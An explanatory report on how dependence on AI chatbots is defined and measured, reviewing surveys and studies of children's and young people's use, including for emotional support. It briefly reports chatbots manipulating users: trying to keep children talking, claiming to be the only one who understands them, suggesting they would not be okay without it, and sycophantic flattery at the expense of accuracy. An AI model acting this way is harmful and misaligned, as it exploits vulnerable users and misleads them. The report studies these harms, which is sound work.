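# Dependence and over-reliance on AI assistants: the evidence, its use in product design, and how healthy use might be measured

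## What counts as dependence on an AI assistant?

Dependence on AI assistants means needing a chatbot for things that people otherwise do alone or with one another, such as calming down after a bad day, passing a lonely evening, starting an essay or making a decision. These chatbots run on large language models, which learn to produce fluent replies from enormous amounts of text, and they reached the general public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Concern about dependence soon followed, much of it about children and teenagers. Charities, doctors, regulators, universities and the AI companies themselves now publish on the subject. But they use "dependence" to mean several different things, and readers can easily mistake a finding about one for evidence about another.

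### Assistants and companions

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a general-purpose chatbot that its maker markets for tasks, information and learning. An AI companion, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a chatbot that its maker markets for friendship, romance or emotional support. These definitions rely on marketing because little else reliably separates the two. Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) also sorted products by how companies promoted them in *Talking to machines*, a survey of children by Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety. They noted that both kinds now offer memory, personalisation and human-like interaction.

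An assistant with memory can ask on Thursday how Tuesday's exam went, and one with personalisation picks up the user's tone and interests. A voice adds warmth, which is easy to add. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, made ChatGPT's voice mode more emotionally expressive for some volunteers by giving the model different written instructions. Anthropomorphic design refers to features that make software seem human, such as a name, expressed feelings or the bubbling dots that suggest someone is typing. *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, a May 2026 viewpoint by Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker in JAMA Pediatrics, groups assistants and companions together as "social AI", a category that includes even a search chatbot that opens with "Sure thing!"

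People also use general-purpose assistants for personal and social purposes, so a product's label is a poor guide to what a particular person does with it. In the Australian survey, Herbert and colleagues found that half of the children who had used assistants had used them for something personal or social. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) describes Reddit users talking about loneliness, relationship trouble and questions of faith with general-purpose chatbots that weren't built for such conversations.

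### Heavy use, emotional dependence, problematic use and over-reliance

Heavy use means only a large amount of time or messages. A programmer might keep an assistant open all day, read and test the code it produces, and grumble and work more slowly when the service goes down. She would be at the lowest level of the four-level dependency scale that Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) use in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. At that level, AI is one tool among many and the user functions normally without it. Without the chatbot, users at the second level feel discomfort, those at the third have difficulty functioning, and those at the fourth cannot get through a day. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) likewise caution in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* that heavy chatbot use may stay purposeful and controlled.

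Emotional dependence is needing a chatbot for comfort or company and feeling distress when it is unavailable. A lonely widower who talks to one every night may or may not be dependent. It would help to know whether he lies awake when the app fails or simply watches television instead. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which users reported grief, anxiety and sleep problems after the companion app Soulmate shut down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a stricter definition that includes craving, unhealthy submission and self-deception, so a man who merely misses his chatbot would not meet it.

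There is no obvious point at which comfort from a machine becomes too much. Nguyen and colleagues therefore look for reliance that has become compulsive, shuts out other people or erodes the user's own judgement, rather than measuring its intensity. They also count such behaviour separately from harm. In 114 conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika, they found at least one behaviour relevant to over-reliance in 63.2% and observable harm in 10.5%. The first figure is not a rate of dependence, since a single instance was enough to count a conversation and fewer than one in ten user messages contained any. The second is probably low, because a transcript shows only the harm that comes up in it. Displacement, a harm in which chatbot use replaces contact with people, professional help, sleep or practice, is especially easy to miss. For example, a widower's transcripts might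 never mention the friends he has stopped seeing.

Problematic use is use that a person struggles to control and that harms sleep, work, study or relationships. The idea and most of the questionnaires for it come from research on gaming and internet addiction. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of American children, counted agreement that it is "difficult to start or complete my homework when I can't use AI" as a sign of dependency. That agreement alone is weak evidence, because problematic use also requires that a student has lost control, perhaps by opening the chatbot on evenings when he had decided not to, and that his studies suffer for it. He may also have had trouble starting homework before he used AI. The survey found that children who find it hard to concentrate on assignments use AI for schoolwork more often than others do.

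Over-reliance is leaning on AI where doing so leads to worse decisions or weaker skills. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an act, distinct from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a patient over-relies on a chatbot if she asks whether two medicines are safe together, gets a wrong yes and takes them, even if she has never used a chatbot before and feels nothing for it. If the answer had been right, the same act would have been good use of the tool. Over-reliance is therefore fairly easy to identify in medicine or programming, where someone can check the answer, but hard to identify in advice about whether to leave a husband. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, adds to the danger because users are unlikely to check a wrong answer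 that matches their hopes.

Ibrahim and colleagues use "overdependence" for the slower process in which a person keeps substituting the machine for their own judgement and learning. Overdependence is a form of over-reliance in the broad sense, but it needs different evidence. One bad decision can show that a person over-relied on a single occasion, while overdependence takes months to appear. The categories can also overlap, though over-reliance doesn't require emotional attachment. A programmer who accepts code with a security hole in it has over-relied on her assistant, even if she is no more attached to it than before. Her use isn't necessarily healthy just because it causes her no distress. Healthy use leaves a person's wellbeing, relationships and abilities no worse, and preferably better, so it also matters whether she can still program on her own.

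Ordinary users mean something different by dependence. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 about dependence on chatbots. Seventy-four described themselves as dependent, yet as a group they did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires. Participants associated dependence with constant use for efficiency and handing over more and more to the chatbot, and they worried about losing abilities. Questionnaires derived from addiction research may miss a real problem, which is roughly how Milton and colleagues see it. People may also use the word "dependent" loosely, and the same researchers warn against treating ordinary habits as pathology. Either way, asking people whether they feel dependent will produce different numbers from scoring their symptoms.

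### Who produces the evidence

Much of what the public hears about children comes from charities that research media use. The most prominent is Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that surveys families, rates products and campaigns for laws. Foundations and private donors paid for its 2026 survey, but the charity also has ties to the AI industry. In January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) and OpenAI announced joint support for a California ballot measure that would, among other things, bar companies from manipulating children through emotional dependency. The charity's Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest. Common Sense Media acknowledges that the institute tests some of its funders' products and states that it keeps complete editorial independence. Tech Policy Press reported in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI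 Safety Institute* that the charity rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk". But the charity was already publishing critical assessments before the institute's launch, so a harsh rating is weak evidence about how the funding affects its work now. Industry money could make the charity more lenient, but its campaigning also gives it a reason to prefer alarming figures.

In Britain, the telecoms companies BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media founded the charity Internet Matters, which also works with Google, Samsung and Meta. According to Nominet's *About the research*, the internet-domain company commissioned and funded a survey for Safer Internet Day 2026, and the online-safety charity Childnet led its design. Firms that sell or support internet access have some interest in promoting the message that informed parents can manage the risks.

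Paediatric and psychological bodies advise clinicians and parents, but their members know much more about the children who come to clinics than about those who never need to. Their sources may also be less independent than they appear. In the JAMA Pediatrics viewpoint, Radesky and colleagues disclose that Radesky has received research grants from Common Sense Media, and that Hiniker has received grants from Google and served the US government as an expert witness on manipulative design. Radesky also sits on the Youth AI Safety Institute's board of advisors. These ties don't make their warnings wrong, but warnings from paediatricians and from Common Sense Media are not entirely independent of each other.

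Online-safety regulators such as eSafety can survey at a scale that few academics can afford. They also regulate the companies they write about, and evidence of harm strengthens the case for their powers. Herbert and colleagues acknowledge that their survey drew on an online panel that parents had joined, and that children may hide their use of companions. Helplines hear from people in trouble, often before anyone else does. Their case files can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, because everyone in the files called for help.

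University researchers are often neutral, but some of their studies have co-authors from the technology industry. Four of the eleven researchers on the trial by Fang and colleagues worked at OpenAI, whose product they were testing, and three of the six on the young-adult study by Milton and colleagues worked at Microsoft. Readers can see those ties, but ties in social media research have often been harder to spot. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in leading journals and found that 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, while a reader could have spotted a tie in only 20%. There was little industry-tied research on how platforms themselves work and much more on how users share false news. A tie does not prove bias, and mental-health research showed no such imbalance.

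AI companies have the best data and the most at stake. Two of the four researchers behind *Who's in Charge?* worked at Anthropic, and the team used Claude to classify conversations with Claude. Outsiders cannot repeat the count. Still, Sharma and colleagues reported a finding unfavorable to Anthropic, that users gave higher approval ratings to the conversations most likely to distort their beliefs or decisions.

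### What each kind of study can show

A survey that questions people only once can measure how common something is, but it is poor evidence of the cause. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. This difference could arise because AI use makes children lonely, because lonely children turn to chatbots (reverse causation), or because some third factor produces both the loneliness and the chatbot use (confounding).

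An invented example shows how large a gap confounding alone can produce. In a group of 200 children, half have just changed schools. Of the 100 newcomers, 60 use a chatbot daily, and of the 100 settled children, 20 do. The loneliness rate is 60% among newcomers and 20% among settled children, whether or not they use a chatbot daily. Overall, 40 of the 80 daily users are lonely, or 50%, compared with 40 of the other 120 children, or 33%. Chatbot use has no effect on loneliness in this example, yet the gap is nearly as wide as the real one. Researchers can correct for a confounder only if they have measured it, in this case by comparing newcomers with newcomers. Common Sense Media makes the same point about its own figures.

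A study that follows the same people over time can at least establish what came first. Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 American adults in August 2025 who had answered questions about loneliness and AI use in the summer of 2024. Loneliness and problematic use in 2025 had a correlation of 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Loneliness in 2024 barely predicted problematic use in 2025, with a correlation of 0.03. A one-off survey would have found only the first correlation, which might suggest that loneliness leads to problematic use. The second is weak evidence against that, since a modest effect could easily go undetected in so small a group. Problematic use may have made people lonelier during the year, or some misfortune during that time may have caused both. The researchers measured problematic use only at the end, so they cannot tell who already had the problem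 at the start. The 35 of the original 149 participants who did not return were especially important to such a study, because they were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have a mental-health condition.

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to have personal, non-personal or free conversations, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Random assignment makes the groups roughly similar at the start, including in loneliness, so the trial can test the effects of voice and topic. It can't isolate the effect of time spent talking, because participants chose how long to talk. Those who talked longer ended up lonelier, even after the researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but whatever led them to talk more may also have made them lonelier. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four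 weeks, but this is also weak evidence of the chatbot's effect because every participant had one. As the researchers point out, the fall could reflect holidays or the season. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, far less than someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours a night.

Usage logs are records of real conversations and activity held by the company that runs the service. They do not depend on users' memory or their honesty with a researcher, and they are large enough to count rare events. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300. Privacy limits confined them to single transcripts, so they could not track how a habit formed. Researchers outside the companies can ask users to donate their chats, but only some users agree. The transcripts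 that Nguyen and colleagues analysed came from a survey of 303 companion users, 167 of whom agreed to share their chats. Both kinds of log cover only what happens in the chat. If someone acts on bad advice, regrets it and never returns, the logs do not record the regret, so Sharma and colleagues treat their count of actual harm as a minimum. Logs can also show that a widower talks to his chatbot every night, but not whether he would otherwise have phoned his daughter.

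## How common are signs of dependence among children and teenagers?

In March 2026, 29% of American children who used AI gave at least one answer that Common Sense Media counts as a sign of dependency, according to the charity's June 2026 census. Among children who used AI every day, the figure was 52%. A child can give these answers without emotional dependence or problematic use. Researchers in Australia and New Zealand asked different questions, such as which products children had tried and whether they had become "too reliant". The surveys' rates therefore describe different signs, some much more worrying than others.

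### Common Sense Media's dependency count

For the census, the research firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 online between 18 and 26 March. It reached them through parents on its standing panel, which it recruits mainly by drawing home addresses at random. This helps because a panel that anyone can join tends to attract people who like being online. But SSRS puts the response rate at about 4%, counting every stage from first contact to finished questionnaire. It weighted the answers to match the population on age, region, parents' education and other traits, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how closely parents monitor their children's screen use.

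The dependency count uses three questions, which asked children how hard it would be to stop using AI for a month, whether they agreed with a statement about homework, and whether they agreed with a statement about feeling understood. Answers of "somewhat hard" or "somewhat agree" were enough to count toward dependency.

| Sign of dependency | Children who use AI | Children who use AI daily |
|---|---|---|
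| Would find a month without AI hard | 20% | 42% |
| Has difficulty starting or completing homework without AI | 16% of those who use AI for homework | 28% of those who use AI for homework daily |
| Sometimes feels that AI understands them better than most people do | 11% | 19% |
| At least one of the three | 29% | 52% |

The 29% is made up of 17% of AI users who gave only one such answer, 8% who gave two and 4% who gave all three. If the 14% of children who had never used AI are included, about a quarter of all American children aged 9 to 17 showed at least one sign and about 3% showed all three. Among users, the share showing at least one sign rose with age, from 25% of those aged 9 to 12 to 36% of those aged 16 and 17.

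The figure for daily users has a margin of error of nearly 8 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for the whole sample, because the sample included only about 290 of them. The true figure could plausibly be 45% or 60%. Common Sense Media also made the count only "for descriptive purposes" and set no threshold above which a child is dependent.

### What the three answers may mean

The question about a month without AI produced the highest figures, but they are weak evidence of dependence because an answer may reflect only inconvenience. A girl who uses ChatGPT to check her algebra might answer "somewhat hard" because she would have to wait for her teacher instead. Only 4% of AI users, and 11% of daily users, chose "very hard". Common Sense Media also told the children that AI included the summaries that appear with search results, which three-quarters of them had used, so a child who took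 the question literally would have had to imagine avoiding Google for a month.

The share of children with at least one sign of dependence rose with frequency of use, from 10% of those who used AI less than once a month to 19% of monthly users, 25% of weekly users and 52% of daily users. Part of this rise would appear even if frequent use had no effect on children, because someone who opens a chatbot twice a year has almost nothing to give up.

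The homework question is closer to over-reliance than to emotional dependence. Of the children who used AI for homework, 62% disagreed that they had difficulty without AI, and 22% neither agreed nor disagreed. The census had no question about how those who agreed had managed before using AI.

Feeling understood by AI is the sign closest to emotional dependence. Among children who had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, 25% agreed that they sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do, compared with 3% of users who had never done so. The word "sometimes" makes the statement easy to agree with. Agreement may also reflect a child's disappointment with other people more than attachment to a chatbot. Among AI users who found it hard to make friends, 22% agreed, compared with 8% of those who had no difficulty.

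The count leaves out distress, lost sleep and failed attempts to cut down, which would be better evidence of emotional dependence or problematic use. Common Sense Media asked about distress in earlier research on phones, and 18% of 11- to 17-year-olds said they often felt restless, frustrated or irritated when they could not go online or check their phones. Asking the same question about chatbots would be more informative than asking about a month without AI.

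More reassuringly, 77% of AI users in the census, and 65% of daily users, agreed that they usually try to solve a question themselves before using AI. This finding also calls for some caution, because it is the answer a parent would want to hear. In *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency*, Zimmermann singled out daily users on behalf of Common Sense Media but also reported that 80% of children would not find a month without AI hard.

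### The October census and other American surveys

Common Sense Media ran several surveys in 2026, and their figures are easy to mix up. It published a second census on 27 October, this time about technology and media in general, with a separate sample of 1,211 children aged 9 to 17 (Common Sense Media, 2026). NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported on this census and on a mental-health charity's survey of students. In August, Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) had announced another survey, about schoolwork.

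The October census found that 65% of children had used AI in their free time, while the June census found that 86% had used AI at all. The June figure is higher because it covers school as well as leisure and includes search summaries, image generators and writing aids, not because use later fell. The October figure is more comparable to the 67% of children in the June census who had used a chatbot.

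The published October findings include no count of dependent children, but two are relevant. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that only 4% of children named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without, while 66% of children aged 9 to 12 and 32% of teenagers named YouTube. This suggests that few children put a chatbot at the centre of their digital lives. However, each child could name only one platform, so a boy who would miss ChatGPT badly but YouTube slightly more would not be in the 4%.

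Only 11% of teenage users and 15% of younger users enjoy AI "a lot". The institute suggests that children may treat AI as a tool, like a word processor, or may feel ambivalent about using it. Low enjoyment fits the first explanation well, but it doesn't rule out problematic use, since people can struggle to control a habit that gives them little pleasure. Children who used AI the day before the survey spent about an hour on it. That is substantial, though a typical teenager spends about eight hours a day on screen entertainment.

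An independent Pew Research Center survey supports the American figures for daily use. Pew polled 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 and found that nearly a third used chatbots every day, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. In the June census, 29% of the same age group used some form of AI daily. Both figures measure only how often teenagers use AI, so they don't show how many depend on it.

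### Australia and New Zealand

Herbert and colleagues surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 for eSafety between 2 February and 4 March 2026. They found that 78% had used an AI assistant and 16% used an assistant or companion at least once a day. They used quotas to match the sample to the population on age, gender, region and several other traits, but the sample came from a panel of volunteers and was not random.

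Herbert and colleagues asked children what chatbots had done, not whether the children felt dependent. Of the children who had used an assistant or companion, 8% reported that one had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop, 5% that one had suggested it was the only "person" who really understood them, and 4% that one had suggested they wouldn't be okay without it. Some children reported more than one of these. Such remarks might encourage dependence, but the percentages don't measure how many children are dependent, because a child may ignore the remarks or may become dependent on a chatbot that never makes them. Some children may also have mistaken a routine follow-up question for an attempt to keep them talking.

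Among surveyed children who had talked to ChatGPT about personal things, 9% began doing so the first time they used it, 34% after using it a few times and 35% after using it lots of times. Herbert and colleagues suggest that children start with practical tasks and become more personal as they grow familiar with it. That is plausible, but the children were answering from memory, and some may have had no personal problem to discuss at first.

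*Generative AI And Young People In Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) surveyed 1,202 people aged 13 to 24, of whom 96% were under 18. It was produced by Netsafe, New Zealand's online-safety charity; AISF, a self-regulatory forum for the safety of AI products; and The Light Project, which trains people who work with the young. From a list of harms that had affected them personally, 11% chose "became too reliant on AI tool", more than chose any other harm, while 74% chose "none of these".

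AISF, Netsafe and The Light Project did not define "reliant", and they acknowledge that respondents may have been thinking of schoolwork, other tasks or emotional support. Many may have meant, like the young adults whom Milton and colleagues questioned, that they were handing over too much of their work. Reliance was the most common harm on the list of seven personal effects, but incorrect information came first, at 60%, on a separate list of risks that respondents had merely encountered.

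The format of the question also affects the result. The three organisations say that a few questions accidentally allowed only one answer instead of several. The question about personal harms was almost certainly one of them, because its percentages add up to exactly 100. A girl who had become too reliant on a chatbot and had also acted on its bad advice would have had to choose between the two. The 11% may therefore be too low, and the harm picked most often may not be the most common. Fewer than 4% picked having spent more time or money than they meant to, the option closest to a loss of control.

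The sample could have made the 11% figure too high or too low. Respondents selected themselves, 70% were female, three-quarters lived in Wellington or Auckland, and many apparently took part through their schools. Some were strongly critical of AI, and teenagers who disapprove of it may be more likely to call their own use excessive. The figure is good evidence that some young people worry about their reliance on AI, but it is a poor estimate of how many New Zealanders are dependent.

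### Have 72% or 8% of young people used AI companions?

In 2025 Common Sense Media reported that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion. A year later Herbert and colleagues reported a figure of 8% for Australian children. Both figures can be accurate because the two studies measured different things.

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, which the research organisation NORC conducted in April and May 2025. Before answering, the teenagers read that AI companions were "like digital friends or characters" with whom they could chat about their day, their interests or anything on their minds. The definition covered Character.AI and Replika, as well as ChatGPT or Claude when used as companions, but excluded homework helpers and tools that only answer questions. Of those surveyed, 72% had used a companion at least once,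 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily.

Herbert and colleagues showed children a list of products and asked which ones they had used. They classified each product as an assistant or a companion by how it was marketed, so a child who confided in ChatGPT every night counted as an assistant user, while one who had tried Character.AI once counted as a companion user. Five per cent of the children had used Character.AI, the most popular companion.

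The gap narrows when the Australian figures take into account what children did with the products. Half of assistant users used them for personal or social purposes, which is about 39% of all the children surveyed. The gap narrows further when the comparison is limited to teenagers, because about 49% of Australians aged 13 to 17 had used an assistant or a companion for a personal or social purpose. In the table below, figures marked "about" are calculated from percentages published by Herbert and colleagues.

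| Survey | Group | What it counts | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | US, 13–17 | Has ever used a companion, or an assistant as a companion | 72% |
| Herbert and colleagues | Australia, 13–17 | Has ever used an assistant or companion for something personal or social | about 49% |
| Herbert and colleagues | Australia, 10–17 | Has ever used an assistant for something personal or social | about 39% |
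| Robb and Mann | US, 13–17 | Uses companions for social interaction or relationships | 33% |
| Herbert and colleagues | Australia, 10–17 | Has ever used an assistant for a social purpose, such as role play or chatting about interests | about 22% |
| Herbert and colleagues | Australia, 10–17 | Has ever used a product marketed as a companion | 8% |
| AISF, Netsafe and The Light Project | New Zealand, 13–24 | Has used a companion in the past six months | 2.6% |

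The Australian 39% and the American 72% measure different things, however. The 39% includes children who asked for advice about their physical health, and a child who asks ChatGPT about a sprained ankle isn't looking for company. Herbert and colleagues also classed jokes, fun facts and other entertainment as functional use, whereas an American teenager who joked around with ChatGPT could reasonably have counted that as using a companion.

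The American survey's own results suggest that its definition included a good deal of ordinary use. Forty-six per cent of the teenagers saw AI companions as a tool or program. Only 33% chose any social use, which included practising conversation, emotional support, role play, friendship and romance. The most common reasons users gave were entertainment (30%) and curiosity about the technology (28%). Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) nevertheless reported that 72% of American teenagers "use AI for companionship", although that figure counted everyone who had tried a companion at least once, for any reason.

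The Australian figure may be too low for a different reason, since children may hide their use of companions. Many told the researchers about use their parents did not know about, as only 43% of the parents whose children reported using a companion were aware of it. It is impossible to tell how many other children kept quiet. Only 45% of companion users reported any of the personal purposes on the list. Herbert and colleagues think some may have been reluctant to disclose such uses, or may have used companions in ways the survey did not cover.

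Wording explains better than age why the New Zealand figure of 2.6% is so far below the American one. Thirty per cent of the New Zealand respondents had used AI for personal advice or emotional support, and most of those must have used something they did not regard as a companion. The New Zealand survey also asked only about the past six months. In Australia, 8% of children had ever used a companion, but half as many had used one in the past four weeks. AISF, Netsafe and The Light Project suggest that their figure is lower because their respondents were younger, but age can explain little of the difference. Almost all of the New Zealanders were 13 to 17, the same range as in the American survey, and in Australia companion use was about the same at 13 to 15 (10%) as at 16 and 17 (9%).

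Differences between the countries may explain some of the remaining gap, but the surveys can't separate them from differences in wording. For most purposes, the 72% is best read as the share of American teenagers who had ever chatted with an AI about more than a task. The 8% is the better figure for a policy that applies only to products marketed as companions, such as an age limit on Character.AI. Such a policy would not affect most of the personal use in Australia, because it happens on assistants.

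### Stronger signs of emotional reliance

Some of the other survey questions come closer to measuring dependence than whether a teenager has ever used a companion, which is not a sign of it. In the American survey, Robb and Mann found that 6% of companion users (about 4% of all the teenagers surveyed) spent more time with companions than with friends, including 1% who spent much more. A third of users had chosen to discuss something important with a companion instead of a person, but only 4% did so frequently. In the June 2026 census, Common Sense Media asked children where they would turn first to talk about their feelings or personal problems. Five per cent chose a chatbot, 56% a trusted adult and 32% a friend.

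These answers suggest that strong emotional reliance affects a few per cent of children, far fewer than the 29% of AI users with at least one sign of dependency or the 72% of teenagers who had tried a companion. Even these stricter signs don't always indicate dependence. A boy may spend more time with a companion than with friends because he has just moved to a new town, and drop the chatbot once he makes friends. The true figure could also be higher, since the most isolated teenagers may be among the least likely to have a parent who joins a survey panel and passes on the invitation. Even a few per cent is a large number of children, since Australia has around 2.5 million aged 10 to 17 and each percentage point represents about 25,000 of them.

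## Which young people turn to AI for emotional support, and how do they fare?

Few children seem to rely heavily on a chatbot for comfort, but many more have tried one when they felt bad. By November 2025, about one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice. In several large surveys, young people who seek this kind of support are lonelier or have worse mental health than those who don't. Many of them report that it helped, at least at the time.

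### How many ask for help

The research institute RAND surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 twice in 2025. *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2025) describes the first survey, of 1,058 people in February and March, using panels that recruit by random sampling. The researchers avoided clinical terms so that the youngest would understand, and asked about advice or help when feeling "sad, angry, or nervous". They found that 13.1% had sought such advice or help from AI. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share was 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people nationally, in the second survey, of 1,009 people in November.

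A rise of six percentage points in nine months is unlikely to be chance alone, but it doesn't mean that regular use grew. In the first survey, 65.5% of those who had sought advice did so at least monthly, which is 8.6% of everyone surveyed. In the second, 42.8% did, which is 8.2% of everyone surveyed. If both surveys asked about frequency in the same way, the share of regular users stayed about the same, and the growth came from people who had sought advice once or only occasionally. The share of people who have ever used a new technology also tends to rise over time, because those who tried it once and never again still count.

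McBain and colleagues also found that 63.3% of users had told nobody about their use, so no parent or friend is in a position to notice if a chatbot gives them bad advice. But their silence is weak evidence that they are hiding something, since teenagers don't usually tell people what they look up online either.

Other surveys have produced figures from about a tenth to well over half. The Jed Foundation (2026), an American suicide-prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. In a July preview of the results, it reported that nearly three in five had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026), which announced the full study in October, put the share at "more than half" and added "overwhelmed" to the list of feelings. A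 larger share, four in five, had used AI for any purpose, including schoolwork.

The Jed Foundation's figure is about three times RAND's, probably because it covers a broader range of uses. A student who gets ChatGPT to outline an essay she is stressed about has used AI while stressed without asking it for emotional support. When the charity asked about particular purposes, nearly a third of students had used AI for advice on relationships or solving problems, and just over a tenth had talked to it for company.

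Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students* surveyed 39,761 children in Grades 4 to 12 (roughly ages 9 to 18) between May 2025 and March 2026, and 21% had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships. In Common Sense Media's June 2026 census, 37% of children who used AI, or about 32% of all children, had discussed feelings or personal problems with it.

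| Survey | Group | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Jed Foundation | US middle and high school students | Used AI when sad, stressed or lonely | nearly 60% |
| Common Sense Media | US, 9–17 | Has ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | about 32% |
| Nelson Voice | Ontario, Grades 4–12 | Has asked a chatbot for help with feelings or relationships | 21% |
| McBain and colleagues | US, 12–21, November 2025 | Has ever asked a chatbot for mental-health advice | 19.2% |
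| Dolan | US, 12–21, February–March 2025 | Has ever asked AI for help when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |

The RAND figures are the best guide to how many young Americans deliberately seek help from AI, because the samples were random and the question was narrow. The Jed Foundation surveyed only schools and districts enrolled in its own mental-health programmes. Those schools may have joined because their students were struggling, or pay more attention to mental health than most.

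### Who they are

Girls and young women seek this help more often than boys and young men. After adjusting for age, region and other traits, McBain and colleagues estimated that the odds of having sought it were 2.1 times as high for girls and young women. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't, so this means they were somewhat less than 2.1 times as likely to have sought help. The ratio and the overall rate of 19% would both fit if roughly 25% of girls and young women had done so, compared with 13% of boys and young men.

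The evidence on age is less consistent. In the second RAND survey, the odds of seeking advice from AI were 3.65 times as high at 18 to 21 as at 12 to 14, and the Ontario researchers also found that older students sought emotional support more. But the Jed Foundation found that middle school students were more likely than high school students to use AI when sad, stressed or lonely, although they used AI less overall. Differences in the surveys' wording may explain this. Getting advice requires putting a problem into words, which is easier for a 19-year-old than for a 12-year-old. But a 12-year-old who makes silly pictures with AI after a bad day would also count as using it when sad.

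In Ontario, gender-diverse students and those from racial minorities turned to chatbots for support more often than male and White students did. But minority groups differ in how they respond to AI. The health-data company Surgo Health sorted young Americans into six types of AI user, and The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) reports that LGBTQ+ youth were more likely than others to be anxious sceptics who keep their distance from it. Hispanic users were more likely to be "Emotionally Entangled Superusers", who turn to AI for connection when they lack support elsewhere. These superusers made up 9% of the sample. Another 10% also used AI frequently but were optimistic and mostly interested in learning and making things, so heavy use alone doesn't identify the young people at risk.

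Surgo Health's survey also asked why young people turn to AI. The company interviewed 1,340 people aged 13 to 24, online and by telephone, in October and November 2025, according to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*. The Jed Foundation helped design the questions about seeking help. Its article on the results, *AI Can Be A Bridge To Care*, says that 12% of all the young people surveyed had used AI for their mental health, but its February announcement says that 12% of those who reported mental-health struggles had done so. If the announcement is correct, the share of all young people who used AI this way would be lower than 12%.

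Of the young people who had used AI for emotional support, 65% said they did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Young people were two to three times as likely to have used it if their caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or if they hadn't known that professional help was possible. Users also reported more trouble with cost and transport than non-users did. These obstacles were worst for boys, younger respondents, and Black and Hispanic respondents.

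In a RAND study, McBain and colleagues found that people who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months had 1.89 times the odds of using a chatbot for advice. This finding and the evidence that young people are shut out of care can both be true. Distress gives teenagers reasons to see a doctor and to ask a chatbot, so the two go together in the population as a whole. A boy may also see his family doctor once, then talk to ChatGPT during a long wait for therapy. He would count as having spoken to a physician in one survey and as facing a barrier to care in the other.

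### What users say about the help they get

In both RAND surveys, about 92% of users called the advice somewhat or very helpful. Ganesh Nair, 18, described the appeal to a reporter in an article carried by the Arizona Daily Star: "AI is always available. It never gets bored with you." Writing in The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health, researchers at Arizona State University see potential benefits for emotional development in immediate, nonjudgmental guidance. But they also worry that it could disrupt how teenagers learn to handle relationships with people, according to the university's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026).

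Scientific American's *Teens Are Flocking to AI Chatbots* describes a Stanford University study of students who used the companion app Replika, 3% of whom felt that it had directly helped them avoid suicide. Their accounts deserve to be taken seriously, since few people are better placed to say what stopped them. But the finding doesn't show how many lives the app saves on balance. The study couldn't establish what the same students would have done without Replika, and a survey of current users is likely to miss those who gave up on the app after it upset them.

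Surgo Health's respondents were less satisfied. Half felt neutral or negative about the support they got from AI, and one in three wished they had not used it for that purpose. One young man appreciated that it was free and felt a little better afterwards, "but it felt like putting a band-aid on a giant gash". He might well have told RAND that the advice was somewhat helpful, which is a low bar, though the relief he described is real. According to the Jed Foundation, short-term relief was common in the Surgo Health survey but did not reliably lead to a good experience over time. In the first RAND survey, Black respondents were also less likely than White respondents to find the advice helpful. Cantor, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the study could not determine why.

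### Replacing other support or adding to it

In the Surgo Health survey, about a third of the young people who used AI for their mental health had no other source of support. They were more likely to report neutral or negative experiences than those who used AI before, after or alongside professional help. The Jed Foundation concludes that AI should be a bridge to care, not a substitute for it.

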